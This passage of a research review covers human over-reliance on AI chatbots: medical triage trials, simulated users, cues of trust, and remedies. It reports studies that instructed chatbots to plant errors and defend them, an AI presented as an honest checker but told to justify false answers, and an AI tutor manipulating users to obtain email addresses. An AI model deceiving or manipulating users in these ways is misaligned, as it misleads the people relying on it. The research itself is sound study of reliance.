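On average, elicitation lowered scores by 26 points and selection by at least 34. If users had always picked out a relevant condition when the chatbot mentioned one, they would have scored about 69%. If instead every chatbot had performed as well in conversation as it did with the full scenario, but users had still included only half of the right suggestions in their answers, they would have scored about 48%, roughly the same as the control group. Better questioning alone might therefore have helped chatbot users no more than a search engine would. This assumes that users would have been no better at recognising a right suggestion in a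 better-informed reply, which may be too pessimistic.

The models' ranking also changed from one stage to the next. Command R+ scored lowest alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and its users then named the fewest relevant conditions. The differences between models are small enough that chance could explain some of this, but a high score for the model did not guarantee a high score for its users.

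In each conversation, the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final lists had an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Discarding suggestions at random would have kept the share at 34.0%, so users' judgement improved the list only slightly. Assuming users took their answers from the conversation, a correct suggestion was only about 1.2 times as likely as an incorrect one to reach the final list.

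Users can misjudge which suggestions to trust when selecting among them, but some may instead have misread or forgotten a correct suggestion, and the scores don't distinguish these cases.

### What the conversations contained

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. Sixteen users left out relevant information in their first message, and only 7 of them added symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that point to gallstones. Other users asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which invited an answer mostly about stress.

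The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, although the participants were in Britain.

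Two people with the brain-bleed scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages, and it told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second person had said the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign of such a bleed. The first person's omission was a failure of elicitation, but both had described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and a doctor who heard those symptoms would have asked how the headache began.

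A few comments show how users decided what to believe. Two users seemed to treat the chatbot as a person, and one of them wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions against it. This is a sensible check, but it also withholds a fact the chatbot may need. Some users did correct the chatbot. In a kidney-stone case, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, and the user steered it to the right answer.

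Thirty conversations are too few to estimate how common each of these problems was. But they show that information was often missing because the user left it out, and that a chatbot could have prevented much of this by asking.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical chatbots on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested models on 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that each model's scores were largely unrelated to its users' scores on the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

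An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of answers, so it tests neither elicitation nor selection. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a "preformulation gap" between what a patient first says and the orderly case on which researchers test a model. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

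Having a second language model play the patient is cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, telling it to use lay language, invent no symptoms and consult the chatbot before answering. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time. They did much better than real people on both. On the choice of care, they matched the models' score without users, so the simulation showed none of the gap between the models alone and real people using them.

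The simulations were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing the right care, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model. But simulated patients also gave nearly uniform answers, whereas real people varied. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right care either every time or never.

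Later research on other tasks suggests why. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), simulated customers typically gave their full name, email address and order number at once, while real ones might say only that they wanted to return something. AI agents resolved 63.6% of cases with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between their behaviour and that of real users. If simulated users volunteer every fact, the test misses the failures that occur when real users leave facts out and the AI doesn't draw them out. A language model is also unlikely to overlook or forget the same things as a person when it reads an AI's reply.

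### How much the gap depends on the test

The 60-point gap in naming conditions is partly due to the scoring. A model that lists several possible conditions gets credit if any of them is right, whereas participants had to decide which conditions they considered relevant and named only one or two. A fairer comparison would also require the model to choose a short list.

The choice of care avoids this problem because the model and the person each give exactly one answer. On that measure, the average gap was about 12 points. It was about 20 points for GPT-4o and small enough to be due to chance for Llama 3. The trial is therefore good evidence of assisted underperformance, but the widely quoted fall from 94.9% to 34.5% is a poor guide to how much worse people's decisions were.

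Acting out a scenario could bias the result in either direction. Real patients can answer a follow-up question about their pain from experience, and they have more reason to read the reply carefully than someone paid £2.25. But participants had the relevant symptoms written down for them, whereas a real patient has to notice them and put them into words, perhaps while frightened. The scenarios also covered common conditions, which probably helped the control group, since a search engine may be less useful to someone with a rare disease.

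### Newer models and real patients

Stronger models were already available when Bean and colleagues published their results in February 2026. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. No published trial seems to have repeated the whole comparison using members of the public and models from 2025 or 2026.

The closest study is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial that enrolled 6,360 people. It was designed to compare people using the DeepSeek chatbot with doctors, the model alone, and people using a search engine. The trial finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to have been published.

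Tests without human users can't show whether the gap persists. In the main test of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), every message contained all the facts needed for the right decision, so no accuracy could be lost through missing information. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* found no overall improvement across 16 ChatGPT models in choosing the level of care for 45 cases, and the best model scored 78%.

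The format of a test can considerably change how well a chatbot appears to judge symptoms. An evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, found that it underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) objects that the evaluation forced the chatbot to pick one of four letters and kept it from asking questions. A real user would let the chatbot ask questions but might not answer them fully.

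The best recent evidence on elicitation comes from *SymptomAI*, a Google study in which Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) had 13,917 Fitbit app users discuss their real symptoms with a chatbot built on Gemini. They randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four kept asking questions before settling on a final list of possible diagnoses.

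The researchers checked these lists against diagnoses that some participants had received from a doctor. The four versions that interviewed users were on average 27.6% more accurate than the version that let users lead. Versions that followed the questions doctors learn to ask included the diagnosis in their top five 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for versions that chose their own questions, but this difference could be due to chance. Participants reported the diagnoses themselves, and some may have known theirs before they described their symptoms, so the absolute figures are less reliable than the comparison between versions.

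A chatbot can therefore recover part of the accuracy lost to poor information from users by interviewing them, even when they don't know which symptoms matter. Breda and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy in the Oxford trial largely to users giving incomplete or misrepresented information, but more than half of that fall came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. Their own study scored the chatbot's list of five diagnoses rather than the participant's conclusion, so it can't show whether people would have picked the right one.

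Users may still struggle to pick out the right information from a chatbot's answer, however well it interviews them. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients, includes an example reply to someone who feels dizzy. The reply contains relevant medical information, but a lay reader would struggle to work out from it what to do now. People with some medical knowledge may cope better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who used a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. The Oxford participants saw no such improvement, though the cases and models also differed.

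A trial that began recruiting in July 2026 tests remedies for both losses. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* (2026) will give 220 people either standard GPT-4o or a version that first asks about their history, then lists possible conditions with the likelihood of each and a recommended level of care. Because the second version changes both the questions and the answer's format, the researchers could not tell from a better score which change helped. They could find out by checking, as Bean and colleagues did, how often each version mentioned the right condition and how often the user kept it.

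## Which features of an answer make people believe or doubt it

The Oxford participants picked out a chatbot's correct suggestions only slightly better than chance. Experiments with short questions help explain why, because researchers can show everyone the same answers and change one feature at a time, such as length or tone. The results suggest that people accept wrong answers partly because of the answers' style, and often reject correct ones because they already believe something else.

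### Length

A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so researchers can calculate how confident it is in an answer. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of that confidence the text conveys. The study's 301 participants, recruited online in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

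In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, participants had rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained a good deal of information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

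In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. Participants trusted longer replies more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

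A detailed explanation from a person is often a sign of knowledge, because people struggle to write fluently about subjects they don't know. It is a much weaker sign from a language model, which can write a fluent paragraph in support of almost any answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may add to the problem, because developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer longer ones.

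### Confident wording

Participants also trusted answers that included "I am sure" more than answers that included "I am not sure". This is sensible if the wording reflects the model's real chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The models were right on about half of all the questions, so participants were doubting answers that were more likely than average to be wrong, but they didn't know which answer to choose instead.

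Confident wording can also make people less likely to report mistakes in an explanation. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a moral scenario, made up of a picture and a short text, with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sometimes planted an error in the reasoning. They also varied its tone with words like "might" or "definitely". With hedged wording, 50.4% of participants reported an error, compared with 40.5% with confident wording. The tone hardly affected their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system.

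These percentages seem to include explanations without planted errors, because they are too low to be averages for the flawed ones alone. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for explanations with a missing step, which suggests that participants also overlooked some real errors.

A numerical confidence score may have less influence than a confident tone. In the trivia tournament, teams gave an AI's score as their reason for only 2.2% of their decisions to revise an answer. They much more often followed agreement between their two AI teammates. Ignoring the scores was sensible, because the decisions that relied on them were right only 52.3% of the time.

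### Visible reasoning

Showing the model's reasoning gives users something to check, but some errors are much easier to notice than others. Park and colleagues found that 69.0% of participants reported an error when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66.3% when it included an invented detail, but only 39.4% when it skipped a necessary step. When the reasoning had no planted error, 15.5% still reported one.

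Unlike a contradiction, a missing step doesn't always interrupt the text. Some readers who reported no error may have filled in the step themselves or thought it too obvious to state, and so judged the explanation reasonable. Missing steps were also the most common fault the researchers found in the ordinary output of six models.

Participants who agreed with a verdict were less likely to report an error in its reasoning. Agreement may have made them read less carefully, but noticing an error may equally have made them disagree. Participants answered the question about errors before the one about agreement, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

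Showing a model's reasoning can also make its wrong answers more persuasive. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw a model's reasoning accepted 64.5% of its answers as correct, and 41.9% of those were wrong.

Gor and colleagues looked for the features that made trivia players choose one AI's explanation over another's. Players favoured explanations that contained quotations or closely resembled the question's wording. A language model's ratings of how coherent the reasoning was and how well it showed understanding of the question were a better guide to whether the AI was right. This comparison is a little unfair to the players, because a language model that knows the answer may rate a correct explanation as showing better understanding. Explanations that tied their answer to specific clues in the question were both more likely to be right and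 more likely to persuade players.

### A chatbot with planted errors

People using a chatbot for a longer task have more chances to catch its mistakes. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people from two universities worked with a chatbot that gave false information. The participants ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task and could search the web.

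The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, to include plausible errors and defend them if challenged. It put the survival items in the wrong order, misreported 11 facts from the article and gave 20 pieces of false travel information. For the summary and the travel plan, they measured over-reliance as the share of these errors that remained in the participant's work. For the ranking task, they measured it as how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

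A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. The researchers divided the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used a program to group similar stretches, and compared the groups with the participants' over-reliance scores.

| Task | Behaviour that went with accepting more errors | Behaviour that went with accepting fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | Pasting five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasting one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text afterwards |
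| Travel plan and summary | No distinctive opening behaviour | Reading the task carefully before starting |
| Survival ranking | Going back to the chatbot for each item | Reading its reply, then ranking several items independently |
| Survival ranking | Pausing, asking the chatbot, then adopting its answer | No matching pattern |

The hesitation in the last row suggests that doubt alone does little to protect people from a chatbot's errors. People who paused and questioned the chatbot suspected an error, but they were asking the same chatbot that had made it, and the researchers had told it to stand by its mistakes. An ordinary chatbot might have corrected itself, or might have abandoned a right answer under pressure. This pattern also came from only nine people.

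Copying may result from trust as much as it causes errors. Someone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes any mistakes in it, but someone in a hurry may both paste more and check less. Liu and colleagues didn't assign people to work in different ways, so making users paste less might not make them more careful. The study also measured only the false information people kept, not the true information they discarded, so a participant who distrusted everything would have looked like an excellent judge.

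### When an answer conflicts with a belief

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 604 people factual questions with two possible answers and showed them a reply from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Many of the questions had surprising answers. For example, more people have been to the bottom of the Mariana Trench than to the surface of the moon.

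Participants treated right and wrong answers differently, but in the wrong direction:

| | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with Theta | 70.7% | 79.7% |
| Confidence in final answer, out of 7 | 4.82 | 5.10 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| Time spent | 71 seconds | 63 seconds |

The difference in agreement was not quite statistically significant, but the other three differences were clear. People hesitated over the right answers, probably because those answers contradicted their intuitions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), whose design Chen and colleagues reused, had found the same pattern in agreement. Participants ended up with the right answer about 45% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss.

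In the trivia tournament, teams adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time when they had no answer of their own or weren't confident in the one they had.

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. It can lead users to find reasons to reject a chatbot's correct answer when they are attached to their own, or to accept its mistakes when they believe it is usually right.

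Recchia and colleagues studied the second case. They told 192 people that a chatbot was right most of the time, but not always, and asked each four difficult two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned the chatbot, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Reading arguments for both options beforehand made people defer less and helped them when the model was wrong, but did not detectably improve overall accuracy.

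In a second study, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Participants may have shown confirmation bias by searching mainly for support, or they may have found web pages containing the same mistake.

The tournament is a less certain example. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams usually kept their own. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but if the two AIs were equally reliable and made unrelated mistakes, their answers would cancel out, and the team would have good reason to keep its original answer. Bias is a better explanation if the team had seen that the dissenting AI was more reliable.

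### When overriding makes sense

Rejecting an answer because it conflicts with a belief is rational if the belief is more reliable than the answer. Suppose a user feels 95% sure of each answer to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, then compares them with a chatbot's. If the user's mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, their disagreements turn out as follows:

| User's actual accuracy | Chatbot's accuracy | Only the user right | Only the chatbot right | User right when they disagree |
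|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 70% | 80% | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| 95% | 98% | 19 | 49 | 28% |

In the first row, the user should keep their own answers, although each disagreement should lower their confidence from 95% to 83%. In the second, they feel just as sure but are right only 70% of the time, so they should switch to the chatbot's answers. They should also switch in the third row, where their confidence is accurate but the chatbot is right more often than they are. A user who was right to override an older model can therefore end up with more wrong answers by overriding a newer one, even if they know as much as before.

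The rule is to override the chatbot only when one is more accurate than it on that kind of question. This assumes that the user has no other information. If the reply includes evidence the user can check, that evidence should count too, but confirmation bias can lead them to discount it. A user who dismisses good evidence merely because it supports the other answer counts their own belief twice, much as the radiologists counted the same shadow twice.

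By this rule, the people who overrode Theta were mostly making a mistake. Theta was no more accurate than a coin toss, but their intuitions were even less accurate on questions with such surprising answers.

### Handing over a question in advance

People sometimes have to decide whether to rely on an AI before they see its answer. In the buzzer round of the trivia tournament, any team member, human or AI, could interrupt a question to answer it. A wrong interruption lost the team points and barred the whole team from answering that question. Teams could prevent an AI from doing this by muting it, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game.

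Gor and colleagues recorded 387 decisions about whether to mute an AI, made by nine teams of experienced players. The best predictor was the AI's recent accuracy. Teams also muted AIs more often on subjects where AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Given a description of a large-headed man in a colourful top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

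The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on, and that these teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The ninth was a strong team that muted its AIs too readily. These are estimates because nobody knows whether a player would have answered correctly if an AI had not answered.

Teams had more trouble with timing. Only 9% of their muting decisions came at the best moment. They waited too long in 73%, so the AI could go on losing points, and muted it too early in 18%, by an average of about ten questions in a game of twenty. Over-reliance was therefore more common than under-reliance, but under-reliance lasted longer when it happened. When teams could see an AI's answer, however, under-reliance was more common.

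### How well people can tell right from wrong

People have some ability to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants were more suspicious of the wrong answers but usually still believed them. Measured in log-odds, they moved about twice as far towards the model's answer when it was right as when it was wrong. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the model's answer would have ended at about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

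Some of that difference came from the chatbot. The researchers read 72 conversations in which a participant got the question right although the model had got it wrong when asked directly. In 20 of them, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both.

People readily notice contradictions in an answer. Chen and colleagues put one into half of Theta's replies. Agreement fell from 85.2% to 62.3%, and the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question rose from 22.0% to 43.4%. Accuracy was the same with and without a contradiction, because the researchers had put contradictions into right and wrong answers equally often. In ordinary use, contradictions might appear more often in wrong answers, and doubting answers that contain them would then be useful.

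Practice may also help. When their two AIs disagreed and one was right, the trivia teams chose the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% by the end. The players were keen and learned the correct answer after each question, feedback that people asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually don't get.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Most of these participants were online workers or students answering questions that didn't matter to them. Someone about to act on an answer might check it more carefully, or might be too rushed or frightened to check it at all. Short questions also leave out many of the checks a user could make, such as trying advice to see whether it works.

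The experimenters also controlled how often the AI was wrong. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. As with planted errors, so many wrong answers make over-reliance look more common than it would be with a more accurate model. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which cues influence people than of whether people over-rely or under-rely more often.

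Wording seems to matter less in real conversations than in the laboratory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 chatbot answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and received a relevant reply from the user. In 28.7% of these replies, users asked the chatbot to support its answer or disputed it. They did either only slightly more often when the answer expressed uncertainty. The conversation's subject, purpose and stage predicted users' reactions better than the features of the answer did, though neither predicted them well.

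Questioning was also unevenly spread. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than help with writing, perhaps because a failed computer command makes a mistake obvious. The transcripts don't show whether the answers were right, and a user who silently checked one elsewhere looks the same as a user who believed it.

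## Attempts to help users judge answers better

Users could try to avoid these errors, for example by asking for arguments against an answer or looking up its source. Researchers have tested many such methods, and most had a larger effect on how much people trusted the answers than on how well they told right answers from wrong ones. The same method can therefore raise users' scores with one model and lower them with another, depending on how often each model is right.

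### Arguments for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested whether explanations help people judge answers they can't easily check. High-school graduates saw eight problems from India's engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1, and said whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five formats and paid them 25 cents for every correct judgement.

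The last column of the table is a calculation that assumes people would still accept right and wrong answers at the same rates if the model were 90% accurate.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements in the study | Correct judgements with a 90% accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 59% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 71% |
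| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 66% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 72% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more right answers and, to a lesser extent, more wrong ones. With arguments on both sides, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw only the answer. The summary also had both effects, according to the paper's own figures, although the paper describes two-sided arguments as the only format that did. The full reasoning led to just as many correct judgements as the two-sided arguments. Each format was tested on only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

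If the model had been 90% accurate, the two formats that made people most trusting would have produced the best judgements, though accepting every answer would have worked better than any of the formats. Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which format helped. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helpful, compared with 72.4% of the two-sided ones, although the one-sided arguments led them to accept the most wrong answers.

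### Source passages or an AI's explanation

Showing people the source gives them evidence that doesn't come from the model. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation. The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible false ones and used these for 30% of the answers.

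The first two rows of the table are calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy figures.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

People who saw the AI's explanation failed to spot more than half of the false answers, while those who saw paragraphs rejected more of the true answers. The difference was greatest for lists and summaries. One paragraph can show that a study took place in Scotland rather than Alberta, but even three may not show whether a list of threats to a species is complete.

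People had a reason to trust the explanations, because Irons and colleagues told them that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it seemed correct. In fact, the researchers had instructed that AI to justify the answer. An AI asked for an honest check might have misled fewer people. Even with these explanations, the third group would have made the most correct judgements if more than about 82% of the answers had been right, assuming acceptance rates stayed the same.

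Explanations seem to help users most when they make answers easy to check. *AI Watchdog (2026)*, a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the task.

### Two suggestions, or part of the task

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested two kinds of partial help on the 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

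Nearly all of the clear benefit came on questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the other questions, people often adopted wrong suggestions, but their accuracy did not fall. It was 24.6% with help and 19.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People rarely knew the answers to these questions, so bad suggestions mostly replaced other wrong answers. People also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

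In the second method, the model split each question into about nine subtasks, gave people the ones it was unsure about, and combined the results into a final answer. This kept wrong suggestions from misleading people, but it also removed the benefit of correct ones. Accuracy was 26.3%, no better than people achieved without help.

Splitting a question into smaller ones can also leave out what the original question was about. Some questions were about whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. For one conversation about gardening, the model wrote smaller questions about gardening, so nobody considered the assistant's behaviour. The method got none of the questions about deception right.

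### Answering before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people must think before accepting advice, for instance by giving their own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans (2026)* traces the idea to safety measures in medicine and aviation, such as checklists. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that it could reduce over-reliance on AI, although the most effective versions frustrated people.

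Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What? (2026)*, a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that forcing has sometimes made automation bias worse. Answering first can also make people rely too little on the AI, as with the veterinary radiologists who seldom changed a diagnosis after seeing its output.

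In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 online workers answer difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, then gave them advice from GPT-4o designed to make them think again. The advice was right half the time.

| Form of the advice | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer and explanation | 66% | 44% |
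| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Argument that leaves the answer unstated | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and unstated answers helped people resist wrong advice, counting cases where their own answer was also wrong. Both also seemed to make people reject more right advice, though these increases could be due to chance. Only the one-sentence reminder improved the balance between accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, and it had no such effect when people estimated how many beans were in a jar. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

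None of the three changes detectably improved users' final accuracy, which averaged 46.1% on the reasoning questions, lower than the 50% accuracy of the advice itself. Leaving the answer unstated raised resistance to wrong advice by 19 percentage points but lowered adoption of correct advice by 8. At those rates, it would do more harm than good if the model were right in more than about 70% of its disagreements with users.

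### A chatbot that compares its reasoning with the physician's

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse a case independently, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, and comment on each. The trial involved 70 American physicians and used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues.

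Physicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing its analysis, and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The AI alone scored 87% or 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Physicians with AI scored between 2 and 8 points below the AI alone, compared with 16 points below in the earlier trial.

Everett and colleagues credit the system's design, but no group in their trial used ordinary GPT-4, so it is uncertain how much the design contributed. A facilitator had shown the physicians how to paste in the whole case, so little elicitation loss was possible. The physicians also had more experience with chatbots. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

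Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering had no clear advantage in overall score over those who answered first, but they scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. When those who answered first then saw the analysis, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. These counts don't show how many correct suggestions the physicians rejected.

The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. The AI was sometimes influenced even when it was told to disregard the physician's answers. If a chatbot repeats a diagnosis because the user has just suggested it, its agreement adds little evidence. Users can keep the chatbot's opinion more independent by writing down their own answer but withholding it until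 the chatbot has replied.

### Training and accuracy ratings

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 60 physicians trained to use language models. Of the 58 who finished, those with access to GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians using it, so access to GPT-4o closed about 70% of the gap between unaided physicians and the model alone.

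Everyone in the trial had received the training, so the results show the value of access to GPT-4o, not of the training. Training also doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* followed planted errors despite 20 hours of training.

In a later trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with errors planted in three (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which averaged the judgements of three other language models.

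Physicians who saw these traffic-light cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The overall score doesn't show whether the cues also made them reject correct recommendations. Unlike a general warning, the cues gave physicians new information about each answer, which could help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A user could get similar information by asking several chatbots to check an answer, though this works less well if the models make the same mistakes.

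### Leaving the decision to the model

The simplest remedy is to accept every answer. The user is then as accurate as the model on those answers, without needing to spot its mistakes.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* shows how hard it can be to improve on an AI's accuracy by choosing between its answers and people's. On 952 questions, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and the majority vote of people without AI scored 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between them scored 69.3%, a gain over the model alone that could be due to chance. The rules used the model's answer for roughly 93% to 99% of questions.

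Only the people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so only the model was right on about 28%. With the same pattern of right and wrong answers, someone who kept 65% of the answers that only they had right would gain 5.8 points over the model, but rejecting about 21% of the answers that only the model had right would cancel that gain. They would therefore need to adopt at least 79% of those answers just to match the model. The CORA physicians, who had a similar resistance rate, adopted 64%.

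Full deference is a good strategy when the model is much more accurate than the user and the user can't reliably spot its mistakes, but less so when people have skills the model lacks. In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor tried to manipulate its users, and people detected this about as well as GPT-5-mini did (83.3% versus 81.7%). But people caught attempts to obtain someone's email address, while the model caught suspicious links. Dividing the work by type of question could therefore work better than full deference, consistent with the better results for divided work in the 2026 meta-analysis.

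These calculations count every mistake equally. If one wrong answer could be disastrous, a quick and reliable check can be worthwhile even when the model is nearly always right. A user can defer to the model on most questions and check only the answers where a mistake would do the most damage.

Deferring to the AI also doesn't recover the accuracy lost when users ask poor questions. In the Oxford trial, a user who copied every condition the chatbot mentioned would still have scored well below the chatbot working alone. Nor does deferring give users the physical skill that some tasks need.

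## Whether novices trust AI more than experts do

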